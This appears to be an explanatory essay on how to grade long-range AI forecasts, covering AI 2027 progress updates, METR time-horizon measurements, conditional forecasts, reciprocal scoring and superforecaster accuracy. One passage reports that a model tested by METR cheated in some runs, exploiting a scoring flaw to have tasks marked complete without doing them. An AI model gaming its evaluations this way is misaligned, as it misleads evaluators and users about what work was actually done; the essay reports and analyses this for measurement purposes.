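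The verdict on *AI 2027* changed again within three months. On 5 November 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. In November, all the forecasters in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed down.

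The earlier grades average many measures since April 2025, while the last one uses a single measure for one company, so they don't contradict each other. That single measure may be the most important, since the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, but it is hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. A checker should record the five-month lead together with METR's range, because the group's calculation starts from the middle of that range.

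### Shorter questions that bear on the long one

Few forecasters publish a month-by-month story. Anthropic has predicted that what it calls powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but says it would have been better to also predict what should happen along the way. Without these intermediate predictions, outsiders have to work out the expected path themselves, and Anthropic can reject their version.

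A forecaster can prevent this by stating how a nearer event would change the long-range forecast. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and gives a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will run a month-long software project without help. If it does, she would raise her AGI forecast to 60%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 20%. These forecasts are consistent, since half of 60% plus half of 20% is 40%. At the end of 2028, a grader can give her a Brier score on the software question and check whether she changed her AGI forecast as she said she would. If she stays at 40%, either she has new evidence pointing the other way or she didn't mean the conditional forecasts.

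Nobody can yet grade the 60% or the 20%. They are based on her belief about how software skill relates to AGI, and someone with a different belief can draw a different conclusion from the same event. If a sceptic would move only from 40% to 42%, the software question is a poor way to settle their disagreement, however precisely they define it.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method for finding more useful questions, which it calls conditional trees. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about what would change their minds on AI risk, and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine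 times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. That figure is rough because it is based on eight people's estimates. It also measures how much they expected to change their minds, and those expectations could be wrong if they misjudged how events by 2030 relate to the risk of extinction by 2100.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025 than those who expected it later. But two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI if one of them thinks high benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI can do real work. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right, because both would make the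 same ones.

Short questions can also be ambiguous. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how a forecaster scored his predictions for the year five months early. He had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and that summer he decided he had been wrong. When he wrote this up, he found the case less clear than he had assumed.

### METR's task lengths

Many forecasters use METR's time horizon as their nearer measure, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel to predict it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and runs an AI model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve passes through 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model would succeed about half the time at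 tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

The measure is useful because it puts weak and strong models on one scale, so people can extend the trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project said that, despite its flaws, the measure was the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming. Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months, and Lifland estimated every four and a half months.

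As models became more capable, METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated in some runs. It got tasks marked as complete without doing them properly, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The estimated 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes.

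The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of how to count cheating changes the result by about a year and a half of progress. A panel's forecast that the horizon would pass 24 hours by the end of 2026 would not be met at 11.3 hours but would be met at 71. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a forecast about useful work, since an employer wouldn't pay for a faked result, but it may underestimate what the model could have done if it had tried the task without cheating. METR didn't regard any of the figures as robust.

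The choice of tasks matters about as much as the counting rule. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's set. Its forecaster had expected the horizon to be about four times longer. He thinks the horizon on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies is a half to a third as long as on METR's set. If METR's figure were 10 hours, the horizon would be about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and between three and five hours on the randomly picked ones.

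In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that ordinary work is the better guide. He finds that the length of the tasks AI completed at OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied, and he says the gap is widening. Redwood Research's forecaster doesn't think it is widening fast. They are measuring slightly different gaps, since Naam compares OpenAI's figures with projections, while Redwood compares two kinds of task at the same point in time. OpenAI could settle part of this disagreement by publishing the same measure every few months for a fixed sample of its own tasks.

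Even the published path can be uncertain. By the end of 2025, the 80% horizon was moving at 104% of the pace that the *AI 2027* model predicted, but at only 66% of the pace on a graph the group had originally shared, which contained an error. The 104% is the right figure for judging the model. Anyone checking what the group told the public has to report the 66%, because readers saw the graph.

It is also unclear how long the tasks must get before AI can replace programmers. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months. By August, the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough, and gave more weight to uplift in programming, which has an endpoint that is easier to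 define.

Its simple version takes the excess of AI-assisted programming speed over normal speed and assumes that this excess doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that programming would be fully automated at 20 times. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. But based on a METR study, he thought the current figure could plausibly be as low as roughly 1.04 times. From there, the excess has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings and moves the date to spring 2030. This two-year difference comes from uncertainty about how useful AI already is, which people could measure now with better experiments.

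The group also made the forecast from time horizons and from company revenue, and was surprised and somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement would be more convincing if separate people had chosen the estimates for each method. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing the estimates, but admits that it may have unconsciously steered towards what it already believed.

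### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some long-range questions have no useful indicator that can be checked sooner. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and asks everyone the same question. Each person's score depends on the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median. The organiser can therefore reward forecasters the same week, even if the question is about the year 2100.

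Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this can reward accuracy because, if everyone expects everyone else to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to agree on. But forecasters could also agree on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Once they expect one of these answers from each other, none of them gains by changing. To rule out the first two answers, at least one forecaster must always do the serious work, and the others must know it.

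The experiment tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, the researchers asked members of the public to predict ten quantities for 30 June, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. Excluding people who rushed or failed attention checks left 1,284 participants, randomly assigned to three groups. One group knew that the most accurate forecasters would each win $100. In the second, the same prizes would go to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the winners were drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where a lower number means more accurate forecasts.

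| Group | Number of people | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| The superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People who won prizes for matching the superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as people who won prizes for matching the actual outcomes, and both groups did better than people whose prizes were random. On a second measure, which also used the ranges people gave, the group rewarded for matching outcomes did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching superforecasters (−0.61 against −0.51).

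The result doesn't establish that the method works for long-range forecasts. The questions resolved within four weeks, and the superforecasters on the panel were also competing for accuracy prizes, so they had a reason to predict the real outcomes. In a forecast for 2100, each team would only be trying to match the other team's forecasts. Karger and colleagues tested that version with two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters, who predicted how 13 policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams' forecasts converged, and the researchers argue that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government never adopted, so this trial couldn't measure accuracy directly.

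The main danger is that the method rewards conformity. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 but correctly expects the other team's median to be 30%. Her penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 if she says 70% and zero if she says 30%. Her honest answer scores worse even if AGI arrives in 2035.

The mathematics in *Reciprocal Scoring* shows where the assumption enters. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize for agreeing with others, with weight π. Her best answer is a weighted average:

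answer = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π)

If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she will say (70 + 3 × 30) / 4 = 40%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that each person's only information is a private, unbiased reading of the truth. She then expects the others to agree with her on average, so both terms are the same and she gives her honest estimate. This assumption is plausible for next month's oil price, but less so for AGI, because people who forecast AGI have usually read each other's views and know who disagrees with them.

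Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that a forecaster shouldn't expect bias from people with strong records. They make a similar argument about private information, such as an article in a language few people read. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, so the forecaster may as well use it. Large teams help with facts that anyone could find, but they don't help a forecaster who has read the same articles as everyone else and reached an unpopular conclusion.

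The best-scoring answer can also depend on which group a person is scored against. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and the median expert on such risks gave it 6%. To score well, the same person would answer near 1% if scored against the superforecasters and near 6% if scored against the experts. Reciprocal scoring can therefore show how well someone understands a group, but it shows how well they understand the future only if the group understands it too.

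### Does short-range accuracy last?

People who trust superforecasters about 2100 usually do so because superforecasters have been right about the next year. One forecasting tournament makes it possible to test part of this reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

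If short-range accuracy is the right guide, this is a tie and gives no reason to prefer 1% to 6%. Even a clear win for either side wouldn't have settled much, because the resolved questions covered at most three years and concerned matters such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Extinction by 2100 depends on events over 78 years, many of them unlike anything the forecasters have received feedback on. If the most accurate forecasters had all given low estimates of the risk, the researchers would have learned what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, but they would still have had to assume that short-range skill carries over to long-range questions.

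Few long-range forecasts are old enough to grade. Philip Tetlock collected some of them in 1988 and 1997, when he asked experts how likely certain changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years, such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons or its borders moving. When he and his colleagues graded the answers decades later, specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short run.

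This is some evidence that an advantage in short-range forecasting can carry over to longer ranges. Where specialists knew a subject well enough to do better over five years, forecasts stayed useful for longer. But the finding is about subjects and kinds of expert, and it doesn't show that the individuals who did best over five years also did best over 25. Tetlock also chose things that rarely change, which makes long-range forecasting easier. If only 5% of borders move in 25 years, someone who gives every border a 5% chance of moving gets a Brier score of about 0.05 without knowing any geography. AI has changed much faster than national borders, so people forecasting it can't rely on things staying as they are.

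In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), even people who favour scoring such forecasts accept that the gains might be limited to the next one to five years. They argue that these gains would still be worthwhile, since better planning over five years could save many lives. As more of the tournament's other 134 questions resolve, researchers can see whether the people who did best on the first 38 are still ahead, and how quickly any lead shrinks.
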